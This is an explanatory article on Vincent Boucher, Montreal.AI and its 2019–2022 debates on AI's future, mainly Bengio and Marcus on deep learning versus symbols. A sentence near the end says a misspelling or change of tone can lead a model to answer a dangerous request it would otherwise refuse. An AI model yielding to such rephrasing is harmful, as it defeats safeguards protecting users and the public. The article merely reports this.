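# Vincent Boucher and the Montreal.AI debates on the future of AI (2019–2022)

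## Who is Vincent Boucher, and what are the Montreal.AI debates?

Vincent Boucher is a Quebec entrepreneur and the founder and president of Montreal.AI and Quebec.AI. Through Montreal.AI he staged three public debates on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), on 23 December in 2019, 2020 and 2022. In the first, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on data), debated Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a frequent critic of that approach. Boucher moderated the first debate. Marcus co-organised the other two with Boucher and moderated both, and each had sixteen speakers.

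The debates began in 2019 with the best way forward for AI research. By 2022 they had widened to cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad range of human cognitive abilities, and the policies that might govern it. The speakers included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

### Boucher's career

Most public information about Boucher's career before 2019 comes from Boucher himself. On an older version of his website, *Vincent Boucher*, he lists a bachelor's degree in theoretical physics (1996), which he says he completed in one year, and master's degrees in government policy analysis (1998) and aerospace engineering (2000). He did management consulting for the Canadian Space Agency from 2000 to 2002 and founded Montreal.AI and Quebec.AI in 2003.

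The same site makes the bolder claim that in 2016 Boucher "generally ranked first worldwide" on OpenAI Gym. Gym was a collection of simulated tasks that OpenAI released for testing reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. Boucher does not say which tasks the ranking covered or how long he held it. The 2016 entry on Montreal.AI's current home page, *We Choose to Ascend with AGI*, is now the vaguer "OpenAI Gym prominence".

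There is little independent support for these claims. Boucher's list of coverage, *Press*, includes profiles in the newspapers La Presse and Le Journal de Montréal, several television appearances, and an item called "Shooting Stars" in the Canadian Space Agency's employee newsletter. The newsletter item suggests a real tie to the agency, and the Journal de Montréal headline calls him an aerospace brain. But headlines are not enough to confirm degrees or dates, so Boucher's own sites are the only sources for the degrees, the consulting years, the founding year of 2003 and the Gym ranking. The press does confirm his presidency of Montreal.AI and his role in organising the debates.

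### Montreal.AI, Quebec.AI and Mila

In *The ecosystem, ordered by function*, Boucher assigns work with companies and public bodies to one of his two organisations, Quebec.AI, and debate and education to the other, Montreal.AI. Quebec.AI is a private corporation whose home page, *Frontier. AI‑First. Sovereign*, offers strategic advice, help rebuilding a company's operations around AI, security reviews and executive briefings.

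Boucher's older site describes Montreal.AI more grandly, as a research company at the forefront of the field and the largest AI community in Canada. Its calendar, *MONTRÉAL.AI Events*, is mostly teaching and publicity. In early 2021 Montreal.AI advertised two ninety-minute webinars there, one introducing AI to the general public and one on reinforcement learning with OpenAI Gym, and sold a course for executives who wanted to become "chief AI officers". The calendar also lists a symposium with its location still to be announced, an orchestra, a charity gala, and an art auction for which the organisers were "getting ready". Some of these events may not have taken place. The debates are better documented, since outside reporters covered them and universities wrote about their own speakers.

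People outside Montreal easily confuse Montreal.AI with Mila, the Quebec AI Institute. Mila is an academic research institute that Bengio founded in 1993, and by 2022 about a thousand students and researchers and a hundred faculty members worked there. Boucher does not run it, and Montreal.AI is not part of it. People confuse the two because the 2019 debate took place in Mila's building. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, credits Mila as the host and does not mention Montreal.AI. Montreal.AI presents the evening as its own event and thanks Mila for its help. Both accounts can be true if Mila supplied the room and Montreal.AI organised the event.

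### Boucher's views

In 2026, Boucher's website has a great deal on who should control intelligent machines but little on how to build them, which was the subject of the first debate. In *Sovereign intelligence. Institutional command*, he writes that AI is becoming strategic infrastructure on which companies, public institutions and security will all depend. He argues that control over the data, computing, software agents and records behind AI tools therefore matters more than access to the tools, and that institutions must learn to govern AI before it governs them.

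He explains the idea in *Capability under control*. Control over strategy means that an organisation's leaders plan its use of AI as a whole, instead of letting each department choose its own tools. Control over infrastructure covers the models, the data and the means of checking them. Control over evidence requires a record of what someone asked a machine to do, which system acted, what changed, and who checked the result. Control over memory means keeping methods that worked so that the next project can build on them.

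Much of this concerns agents, AI programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Boucher wants each agent to have an identity, so that others can tell which program acted, and a permission, so that its authority has limits. He also wants someone to validate the agents' work and humans to oversee the whole process. Quebec.AI's *Sovereign Manifesto* divides the work in the same way, with agents searching and drafting, validators checking quality and risk, and people making the final judgement. It also calls for Quebec to build and own AI systems that preserve the French language and Quebec's culture, rather than only rent systems from elsewhere.

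Few people would object to keeping records of what an agent did, but it is harder to decide who sets the limits when a company, a government and the public want different ones. Boucher refers only generally to "institutions" and does not answer this question. There is also a commercial interest, because Quebec.AI sells the kind of reorganisation that the thesis recommends. Boucher counts public debate and AI literacy among the infrastructure of AI governance, which gives the Montreal.AI series a purpose beyond publicity, though he does not explain how a debate would change what a company or a legislature decides.

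### AGI Jobs and AGI Alpha

Boucher has tried to turn some of these ideas into software. AGI Jobs is a marketplace in which AI agents do paid work. It runs on Ethereum, a public blockchain, or shared ledger. Small programs on Ethereum, called smart contracts, hold and release money by fixed rules. The marketplace is part of a wider project called AGI Alpha and uses a digital token, $AGIALPHA, as money.

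Montreal.AI's *ASI Access* describes how a job proceeds. An employer publishes a task and locks the full payment in a smart contract. The first eligible agent to apply gets the job, provided it passes an identity check and posts a bond. Once the agent reports that it has finished, validators vote to approve or reject the work within a review period. If they approve and nobody raises a valid challenge, anyone can trigger the payment, part of which goes to the validators. A job can also end in a dispute, an expiry or a refund.

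The design matches the list of what agents need fairly well on identity, permission and validation, but it is weakest on human oversight. In the documentation for *AGIJobManager*, the system's central contract, the developers write that an accountable human should oversee each agent, but concede that this is "policy intent" which the blockchain code does not fully enforce. An agent whose owner paid no attention could presumably still take a job and collect the money.

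Humans do hold power in a related codebase, *AGI Jobs v0 (v2)*, where the owner of the contracts can pause the entire platform, upgrade it and change its economic rules. The developers call this control unilateral. An emergency stop is useful, but it requires a lot of trust in one owner, and it doesn't replace a person who understands what a particular agent is doing on a particular task.

It is hard to judge how much real work passes through the marketplace, because Montreal.AI's home page lists the addresses of the live contracts but not the number of completed jobs. Its showpiece, *To Govern Their Own Kind*, is a paid search for an "architect of recursive AI self-governance", in which three finalists go through trials and seven validators score them. Montreal.AI labels it an illustrative example that users can edit. Quebec.AI's own manifesto sensibly requires such projects to support strong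 claims with real tasks, baselines for comparison, delayed outcomes and independent review. AGI Jobs has not yet published evidence of that kind.

### Boucher on risk and alignment

Boucher does not appear to have published a position on the risk that advanced AI could escape human control, or on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In his manifesto, he calls for AI that is secure, accountable and auditable, but these are standards for well-run products and do not address the larger risk of losing control.

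Boucher comes closest in *Solving α-AGI Governance*, which concerns a large population of AI businesses that trade with one another. Each must stake some $AGIALPHA, which it loses if it breaks the rules. Boucher claims that if every agent has a positive stake and a discount factor δ of at least 0.8, the population settles into a single cooperative Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The discount factor measures patience. At δ = 0.8, a reward one round away is worth 80% of the same reward now, and a reward two rounds away is worth 64%. He cites six million rounds of simulation with 10,000 agents as support.

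The claim is stronger than the evidence for it. Game theorists have long known that patience usually increases the number of equilibria in repeated games. When players care enough about the future, cooperation can last, but so can mutual cheating and many outcomes in between. For the claim to hold, the staking rules would have to eliminate every bad equilibrium, and Boucher states the theorem without a proof. Simulations that end in cooperation show only that cooperation is one possible outcome. In its disclaimer, the project describes the code as a conceptual research prototype and its references to AGI as aspirational.

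Even a correct proof would not address the problem alignment researchers study. Boucher assumes that the agents' payoffs are known, and his rules make good behaviour profitable. Alignment researchers must first deal with the fact that developers cannot be sure what goals a trained system has, or whether a fine would deter it.

### The three debates

Boucher organised the first debate, in 2019. Montreal.AI's archive page for the series, *AI DEBATE 3*, credits him as moderator of that debate and Marcus as moderator of the two later ones. In 2020 Boucher opened the evening and then handed over to Marcus, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AI Debate 2*, a reprinted news report from the technology site ZDNet. By then the plan was to hold a debate every year, but the third came two years later.

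| Debate | Date and place | Format | Moderator | Speakers | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Debate 1, "The Best Way Forward for AI" | 23 December 2019, Mila, Montreal, with a livestream | Two-person debate with audience questions | Vincent Boucher | 2 | 5,225 tickets reserved; 30,000 by the end of the night, according to Marcus |
| AI Debate 2, "Moving AI Forward" | 23 December 2020, online | Three panels | Gary Marcus | 16 | 3,500 registrations; 348 people live on Facebook at the start |
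| AI Debate 3, "The AGI Debate" | 23 December 2022, online | Five panels | Gary Marcus | 16 | No published figure |

The audience figures measure different things. The 5,225 for 2019 is Montreal.AI's own count of reservations. The debate took place in a ground-floor hall at Mila and was free to watch online, as Pressenza's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus on the best way forward for AI* announced beforehand, so most ticket holders probably watched from elsewhere. Marcus mentioned the 30,000 figure a year later, and it could refer to separate viewers or to views of the video. The 348 for 2020 is the number of people present on Facebook at one moment. The difference between 30,000 and 3,500 doesn't show that interest collapsed, because the first is a total from after an event and the second is the number of sign-ups before one.

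The change of moderator matters more because Marcus, who had argued one side in 2019, was helping to run the series from 2020, while Bengio was absent. Marcus now framed the questions, though the later panels included people who disagreed with him. He and Boucher also invited mostly new speakers each time. Of the sixteen speakers in 2020, only the computer scientists Yejin Choi and Francesca Rossi appear again in the *AI DEBATE 3* programme for 2022.

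### Four basic terms

The debates reflect an old division in AI research. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an account of the run-up to the 2019 event, calls the two camps symbolists and connectionists. Symbolists hold that thinking depends on rules, while connectionists expect intelligence to come from wiring together enough artificial neurons and training them well. Four terms recur in their argument.

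Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. These consist of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over a vast number of examples. Any rule the network has for recognising a cat, for example, is spread across its weights rather than written by a person.

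Symbol manipulation is computing with variables, the values assigned to them, and operations that apply to every value of a given kind, as in algebra or ordinary programs. A program that doubles x works even for numbers it has never been given. A network that has learned doubling from examples isn't guaranteed to work for numbers unlike those in its training. But the symbolic approach requires someone to find the rules and represent a messy world in symbols.

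Hybrid AI, also called neurosymbolic AI, combines the two. A neural network might read the handwritten figures on a stack of cheques, and an ordinary program might add them up. Smith uses "hybrid" more loosely, for deep learning combined with any other AI method. The definition matters because a broad enough one would make many working systems hybrid.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed test, and the speakers at the debates did not share one definition. In *City academic participates in the Montreal.AI debate*, Stevenson (2023) describes it as a machine that integrates many kinds of human-like reasoning, without specifying how many kinds or how well. In Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus nonetheless recalls the central question of his debate with Bengio as whether big data and deep learning alone are enough to reach AGI.

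## What did Bengio and Marcus disagree about in 2019?

Bengio and Marcus already agreed before the debate on what was wrong with neural networks. Earlier that year, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* that current methods "seem weak when they are required to generalize beyond the training distribution", meaning that a network can do well on new cases that resemble its training data and still fail on cases that differ in kind. Marcus (2020) quotes the sentence with approval in *The Next Decade in AI*, a long essay written partly in response to the debate. Both men also thought future AI would have to reason.

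Bengio and Marcus disagreed about how AI systems would become able to reason. Marcus wanted engineers to build symbol manipulation into AI systems and combine it with neural networks. Bengio expected better-designed networks to learn to perform the same functions without having them built in.

### Marcus's copying problem

Marcus's favourite example is a network trained on four binary numbers, 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, where the correct output is always the same as the input. Almost anyone shown these pairs concludes that the rule is "copy the input", and would answer 1111 when given 1111. A multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of deep network, typically outputs 1110.

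The trouble is that all four training numbers end in 0. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, traces the error to backpropagation, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. For a weight leading out of an input unit, the adjustment is

Δw = −ηδx

where x is the value of the input, δ measures how the error changes with the signal reaching the next unit, and η is a small number that sets the size of the steps. Suppose η is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. If the input is 1, the weight falls by 0.05. If the input is 0, the weight doesn't move at all, however large the error. Since the last input is 0 in every training example, its weights keep the random values they started with.

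The last output unit's target is 0 in every training example, so training pushes its weights towards values that keep it at 0. When the network receives 1111, the last input is on for the first time, but nothing in training has connected it to the last output. The network copies the first three digits but outputs 0 for the last.

An ordinary program has no such difficulty, because the rule f(x) = x covers every x, 1111 included.

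Marcus tested whether some experience of the last input would help. He built a network with a switch that set it either to copy a four-digit binary number or to invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained it to invert all sixteen numbers but to copy only those ending in 0. It still could not copy 1111, and adding hidden layers did not help.

As Marcus acknowledges, the example proves less than it might seem to, because the result depends heavily on how the designer encodes the input. A network that represents the whole number with a single unit can copy any number by setting one weight to 1, or double it by setting the weight to 2, though it can't learn an arbitrary list, such as a phone book. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) gives a similar result for judging whether two letters are the same. A broad class of networks cannot extend this judgement to letters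 missing from training if each letter has its own unit, but they partly can if the letters are spread over shared units.

Another remedy is to use the same weights at every position, as in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021). Whatever the network learns about copying the first digit then applies to the last. The paper also fairly defends ordinary networks on the grounds that nothing in their design favours copying, since their inputs and outputs are separate sets of units and, in many tasks, differ in number. But someone has to decide to share the weights, and that decision builds in the assumption that all the positions work alike. Marcus's example is best read as an argument that some such assumption must come from somewhere. It does not show that the assumption has to take the form of a symbolic program.

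### Infants and frogs

To show that people make this kind of leap, Marcus points to an experiment he and three colleagues published in 1999. Seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern. Some heard an ABA pattern, such as *ga na ga* and *li ti li*, and others heard ABB. The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables and measured how long the infants looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. Infants who had heard ABA looked longer on hearing *wo fe fe* than *wo fe wo*. Since none of the syllables were familiar, they had apparently noticed the pattern itself.

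Marcus takes this result as evidence that the mind computes with variables from very early in life. Other psychologists accepted that an algebraic rule would explain the result but thought a statistical learner might produce it too. The looking times can't decide between these explanations because they show that infants generalise but not how they do it.

Marcus's engineering argument drew on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He gave it the beginning of a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2's answer was seventeen frogs. Asked about clothes left at the dry cleaners, it placed them "at my mom's house". In both cases it produced the right kind of answer, a number or a place, without keeping track of what had happened.

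Marcus proposed a hybrid system with large stores of abstract knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and an internal model of the situation that changes as events unfold. One working precedent was DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves and played worse without the search. But he conceded that symbol manipulation does not explain learning, and that CYC, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense in logical form, had produced few visible results after thousands of person-years of work.

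### Bengio's plan for System 2

Bengio described his aim using Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Twelve days before the debate, he gave a talk entitled "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning" at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neural networks were already good at intuitive tasks such as recognising a face. Bengio wanted to achieve deliberate thinking within deep learning too, and the papers he recommended for the debate show how he hoped to do it.

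His main tool was attention, a way for a network to choose which piece of information to use. Each available item has a key, which works something like a label, and a value, which is its content. The part of the network that needs information issues a query. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, a paper Bengio co-wrote, give the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

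The network scores how well the query Q matches each key K, then divides the scores by the square root of the key's length d to keep them moderate. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values V. If two items score 4 and 0, their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the output is close to the first item's value.

At the extreme, attention copies one value from one place to another, which is close to what Marcus's perceptron could not do. Each unit in the perceptron always receives its input from the same units in the layer below, whereas attention lets a network choose its input as it runs. Goyal and colleagues compare the selected items to variables in a programming language, though here both the name and the content are patterns of numbers learned from data. Marcus welcomed Bengio's talk of passing variables by name as a sign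 that the two camps were drawing closer.

Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, or RIMs, use attention to divide a network into small modules. Goyal and colleagues observe that most things in the world behave independently and interact only occasionally, like two balls that move separately until they collide. This is hard to represent in an ordinary network, which would have to set nine-tenths of its internal connections to exactly zero to keep ten independent processes fully separate.

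RIMs have this separation from the start. At each moment, every module compares its query with the current input and with a blank input. The modules for which the current input is most relevant become active and update their state, while the others keep theirs unchanged. The active modules can then read from the rest through a second round of attention. Goyal and colleagues report much better generalisation on tasks where some features of the environment changed between training and testing. However, they chose tasks that suit a modular design and say they were not trying to beat highly tuned models.

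### Learning which way causes run

The meta-transfer paper deals with the harder problem of how a network could discover causes. Bengio and colleagues give the example that rain makes people open umbrellas, but opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain. Observations from a single period can't reveal which causes which, because a model that runs from rain to umbrellas and one that runs the other way can fit the data equally well until something changes.

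Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a person carries an open umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Then the climate shifts and it rains on half of all days, while the person's habits stay the same.

| Quantity | Before | After | Which model stores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 20% | 50% | Rain → umbrella |
| Chance of an umbrella if it rains | 90% | 90% | Rain → umbrella |
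| Chance of an umbrella if it is dry | 10% | 10% | Rain → umbrella |
| Chance of an umbrella | 26% | 50% | Umbrella → rain |
| Chance of rain if there is an umbrella | 69% | 90% | Umbrella → rain |
| Chance of rain if there is no umbrella | 3% | 10% | Umbrella → rain |

The correct model has to relearn one number, while the backward model has to relearn all three. If each variable can take N values, a change in the cause requires N − 1 new numbers in the correct model and N² − 1 in the backward one. For N = 10, that is 9 numbers versus 99. A model with less to relearn usually needs fewer examples, so a learner can try both models, see which adapts faster, and take this as a clue to the direction of causation, without being told what changed.

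Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 simulated changes with N = 10. The correct model did adapt faster, and the gap was widest in the first ten to twenty examples, after which the backward model caught up. The advantage is also smaller if the change affects the link between the variables, such as when people stop using umbrellas. A follow-up, *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022), directly measures how much the conditional probabilities change instead of comparing how fast the models adapt, but it also relies on the link from cause to effect staying fixed.

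These were small experiments on artificial data, and in the two-variable tests the researchers had already identified the variables. Finding "rain" and "umbrella" in a stream of camera images is much harder, and they only began to work on that. Marcus said he was "quite sympathetic" to both lines of work but did not think they would be enough. He guessed that networks would need some innate constraint on how they represent causes, which would probably make them hybrids.

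In their exchange after the debate, Bengio replied that he was betting that "deep learning variants can achieve the form of symbolic-like computation" that humans perform, but in a "substrate very different from GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, the rule-based programs of earlier decades). He expected such systems to share some human limits, such as handling only a few levels of nesting, and to avoid the enormous searches that slowed the old programs down.

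### The quarrel over "deep learning"

If Bengio wanted symbol-like computation and Marcus wanted symbols joined to networks, they may have disagreed only about words. They discussed that question over the following week in posts listed on Montreal.AI's debate page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*. Marcus began on 26 December 2019 with "The Deep Learning Pivot", and Bengio responded the same day. On 27 December Marcus published "A research program is not a set of techniques" and Bengio posted his own definition of deep learning. Marcus published the last post, on terminology, on 1 January 2020.

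Before the debate, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, had defined deep learning broadly. The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018) quotes a tweet in which he called it "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions." That definition covers almost anything its designers can train by small adjustments that reduce error. Marcus later recalled, in MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, that during the debate Bengio had committed deep learning only to being "neurologically based."

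Marcus thought this rewrote history, because he saw deep learning as a movement with a record of rejecting symbols. In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he cites a 2015 article in *Nature* in which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called for new methods to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". Wounded pride was also part of his objection. Marcus had warned in 2012 that deep learning was only one part of the answer, and he complains in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that Bengio was saying much the same six years later.

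Marcus has a point about the change of emphasis, but Bengio's position in 2019 was consistent with the *Nature* article. Attention is an operation on large vectors, and Bengio now hoped that such operations would perform the functions of symbols, which would still mean replacing the old rules.

The definitions matter more for some systems than for others. A RIM is deep learning by LeCun's definition, but Marcus might see it as halfway to a hybrid, so he and Bengio could agree on every fact about the system and still argue over the label. In OpenAI's 2019 robot hand, by contrast, a neural network moved the fingers, but the sequence of turns that solved the Rubik's Cube came from Kociemba's algorithm, which a person wrote and the network did not learn, whichever definition is used.

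Bengio and Marcus still disagreed about whether people must build the symbolic machinery or a network can learn it. Jacob Browning and LeCun describe the disagreement this way in Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, where they accept that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation but deny that it must be hard-coded.

Marcus had already proposed investigating this by looking inside a working network and checking whether its parts correspond to those of symbol manipulation. He lists these as variables, the instances they can stand for, the bindings between the two, and operations over variables. A network could contain all four without its designers knowing. If it did, he wrote, it would be "a victory not only for neural networks but also for symbol-manipulation", but if none of its parts matched, he would count that as a defeat for symbol manipulation.

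Marcus's is a sensible test of how minds and machines work, but it is less useful for deciding who won the debate. If a network learned all four parts by itself, it would pass the test and Bengio would also win his bet.

### Reception

The tone of the evening, which *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* describes as "remarkably civil", surprised people who had followed the preceding year of Twitter arguments. Smith thought Bengio and Marcus had common ground on hybrids and differed over terminology and the history of the methods. A year later, in *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, a programmer who blogs as gigasquid (2020) remembered a sharper contrast, in which Bengio argued that deep learning could reach general AI on its own terms and Marcus argued that it could not do so alone.

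The researchers who made the most use of the debate already worked on combining logic with neural networks. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) quote Marcus's case for hybrids at length and return to his copying example. Once a network has learned f(x) = x, they argue, it makes sense to express the function as a symbol and compute with that, because the symbolic version is exact and works for every x. They wanted researchers to stop debating neurons versus symbols and take up the more practical question of whether the network itself or a separate program should do a given piece of symbolic work, and how efficiently each could do it.

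D'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe several answers. Engineers can translate logical rules into a network's starting weights. They can add the rules to the quantity that training minimises, so that the network is penalised for breaking them. Or they can keep the logic in a separate program that exchanges results with the network. The last option is closest to what Marcus had in mind, while the others make his position harder to distinguish from Bengio's. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb had spent about twenty years in this field and were hardly neutral, but their question is better than the one in most accounts of the debate, because the answer can differ from task to task.

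Wang, Yang and Wu (2022) write in *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven AI*, a survey of the same field, that the 2019 debate and a public conversation with Kahneman at a 2020 conference gave the field renewed importance. That is some evidence of influence, but researchers were also turning to hybrids because they had run into the weaknesses of deep learning in their own work.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

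AI systems have improved since GPT-2 had trouble with frogs and dry cleaning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that month of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

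Someone on Bengio's side can argue that neural networks have learned to reason at a level few people reach. Bengio had already said in Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through* (2022) that he believed deep learning could get to human-like reasoning, pointing out that human brains also use "some kind of neural nets". Someone on Marcus's side can answer that Lean is pure symbol manipulation, and that a language model working with a proof checker is a hybrid, just as AlphaGo was.

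The second argument is weaker than it looks. AlphaGo needed its symbolic search to play at full strength, but if Lean only checks a finished proof, it gives people a reason to trust the result without helping to find it. The case for hybrids is stronger when a model uses the checker while working on a proof to discard bad steps, or during training to learn from them.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews the abilities that psychologists once took as signs of symbols in the mind, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways and producing sentences nobody has said before. They conclude that modern networks show these abilities to a degree comparable with humans. Even GPT-2 was better at producing new sentences than Marcus's examples suggest, since about 67% of its sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training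 data. People also make mistakes that a perfect rule-follower would not, and networks can match those mistakes better than purely symbolic models do, which fits Bengio's expectation of human-like limits.

Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols an important role. The networks learned from text, code and mathematics, which people produced using symbolic systems such as grammar and logic. Symbols may therefore be the right way to describe the problem that a mind or a network solves, even if neither solves it by following explicit rules.

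McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) have come closest so far to Marcus's own test, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They looked inside networks for sentence representations built from pairs of a filler, such as "cats", and a role, such as subject. Without roles, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. The researchers fitted an equation with this structure to a network's internal representations, replaced those representations with the equation's output, and found that the network mostly behaved as before. This structure appeared in seven large language models, though none had it built in.

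The researchers could also edit this structure. When the input was "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the network then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This makes it hard to dismiss the structure as a pattern they had read into the numbers.

The equation uses a tensor product, which Marcus discussed in *The Algebraic Mind* as a possible way for a network to bind variables to instances. He added that this does not by itself explain how a network applies operations to those variables. McCoy and colleagues do not explain this either. They have good evidence for the other three parts on his list (variables, instances and bindings), but they studied how networks represent sentences and sums more than how they compute with them. The match is also approximate, whereas a rule such as f(x) =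 x holds exactly.

So far, Bengio has been closer to right than Marcus on the question that divided them in 2019. Networks acquired something much like symbols without anyone building them in, though not quite as Bengio planned. Griffiths and colleagues credit larger networks, far more data, new training methods and the transformer, a design built around attention. Attention was part of Bengio's programme, but they do not list RIMs or the causal adaptation method among the main causes.

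Marcus's complaint about reliability is much weaker now but still has some merit, because a misspelling or a change of tone can lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. His argument about infants has held up better. The infants he studied picked up a pattern in two minutes, and a child learns a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Models trained on only as many words as a child encounters have a much less impressive command of language.

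## What did the 2020 debate add?

Synced reports that Marcus opened the second debate with a new question, "how can we take AI to the next level?" A year earlier, he and Bengio had argued about whether deep learning and big data were enough to reach AGI. In February 2020, Marcus had written that by the next level he meant "robust artificial intelligence", which people could count on, as they would an ordinary adult, to apply what it knows to many kinds of problem. He considered this a more modest goal than AGI.

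People could answer the new question without taking sides on neural networks, which suited a programme that included brain scientists and a law professor. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, earlier that year. One obvious answer was for AI companies to keep making such models bigger, as the industry went on to do, but no speaker defends that plan in the published accounts.

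### Short talks in three panels

The blogger gigasquid, who watched live, fairly described the evening as "not really a debate, but more of a showcase of ideas". Each of the sixteen speakers gave a talk of about three minutes, and Marcus led discussions around them. Nobody had a motion to defend, and the written accounts describe hardly any direct exchanges between speakers. The speakers disagreed, sometimes sharply, but readers have to compare their talks to see it.

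### Pearl's three questions

The sharpest contrast on the first panel was between Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his mathematics of probability and causation, and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who worked at DeepMind. Pearl wanted to give AI systems knowledge about how the world works, while Sutton expected systems that learn for themselves to overtake any that relied on knowledge people had built in.

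In *The Domestication of Causal Reasoning*, an expanded script of his talk, Pearl (2020) defines "deep understanding" as the ability to answer three kinds of question: what we can predict from what we see ("What is?"), what would happen if we acted ("What if?"), and what would have happened if we had acted differently ("If only?").

Suppose a hospital has records for 200 patients with an infection. Half the cases are severe, and doctors give a new medicine mostly to those patients.

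| Patients | Took the medicine | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |

The bottom row is enough to answer "What is?". If we know only that a patient took the medicine, her chance of recovery is 58%, lower than the 70% for patients who didn't take it.

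For "What if?", imagine that the doctors treat everyone. Half the patients are severe cases, who recover 50% of the time with the medicine, and half are mild cases, who recover 90% of the time, so 70% recover overall. If the doctors treat nobody, the figure is 55%. The medicine works, and the bottom row looks bad only because the sickest patients took it. (This assumes that nothing besides severity affects both who gets the medicine and who recovers.)

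"If only?" concerns a single person. Anna was severely ill, went without the medicine and did not recover. If the medicine never does harm, then out of every 100 severe patients, 30 recover with or without it, 20 recover only with it, and 50 do not recover either way. Anna is not one of the 30, so the chance that the medicine would have saved her is 20 in 70, or about 29%. Even a perfect trial would not prove this figure without the assumption about harm, because no patient can both take the medicine and go without it.

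Now suppose that "severe" describes a reaction that patients develop after treatment. The numbers are the same, but the medicine now causes the severe cases, and the bottom row correctly shows that it does harm. Nobody could tell from the table alone which story is true. This is why Pearl rejected what he calls radical empiricism, the view that data are the source of all knowledge. He wanted to supplement data with expert knowledge, common sense, concepts that people pass on through culture, and the innate sense of cause and effect that helps toddlers understand their toys.

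According to Ben Dickson's VentureBeat account of the evening (2021), Pearl added that even if a machine learned this structure from data "by some miracle", people would still need it in a form they could understand. That argument would hold even if Sutton were right about learning.

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also thought that AI lacked knowledge of the world. "We know how to solve a dataset without solving the underlying task," she said, meaning that a network can score well on a test by learning patterns that have little to do with the ability being tested. She also said that people produce new inferences as they reason, rather than choosing from a list of categories. Her work that year combined neural networks with symbolic reasoning, according to Futurium's *Moving AI Forward* (2020). She doubted that larger models would be enough, and warned that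 "GPT-4, -5, or -6 may not cut it."

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

For the debate, Sutton recommended a short essay he had published the year before, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten the alternatives "by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling price of computing. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computing can do little to improve a system except add their own knowledge of the subject. This helps at first, but Sutton thinks it also complicates the system and makes it harder to benefit from extra computing later.

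In his talk, Sutton argued that AI researchers had spent too long on how to build intelligence without agreeing what it is for. He borrowed the idea of a "computational theory" from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that to understand any information-processing system, one must know its goal as well as its algorithm and hardware. Sutton called reinforcement learning the first computational theory of intelligence because it is explicit about the goal, which is to maximise reward. In the usual formula, the agent tries to maximise

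r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the r's are successive rewards and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, like the δ in Boucher's governance model. To do this, Sutton said, an agent needs a policy, a value function and a generative model. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the policy determines which way to turn, the value function estimates how much dirt it can expect to collect from where it is, and the model predicts what will happen if it turns left.

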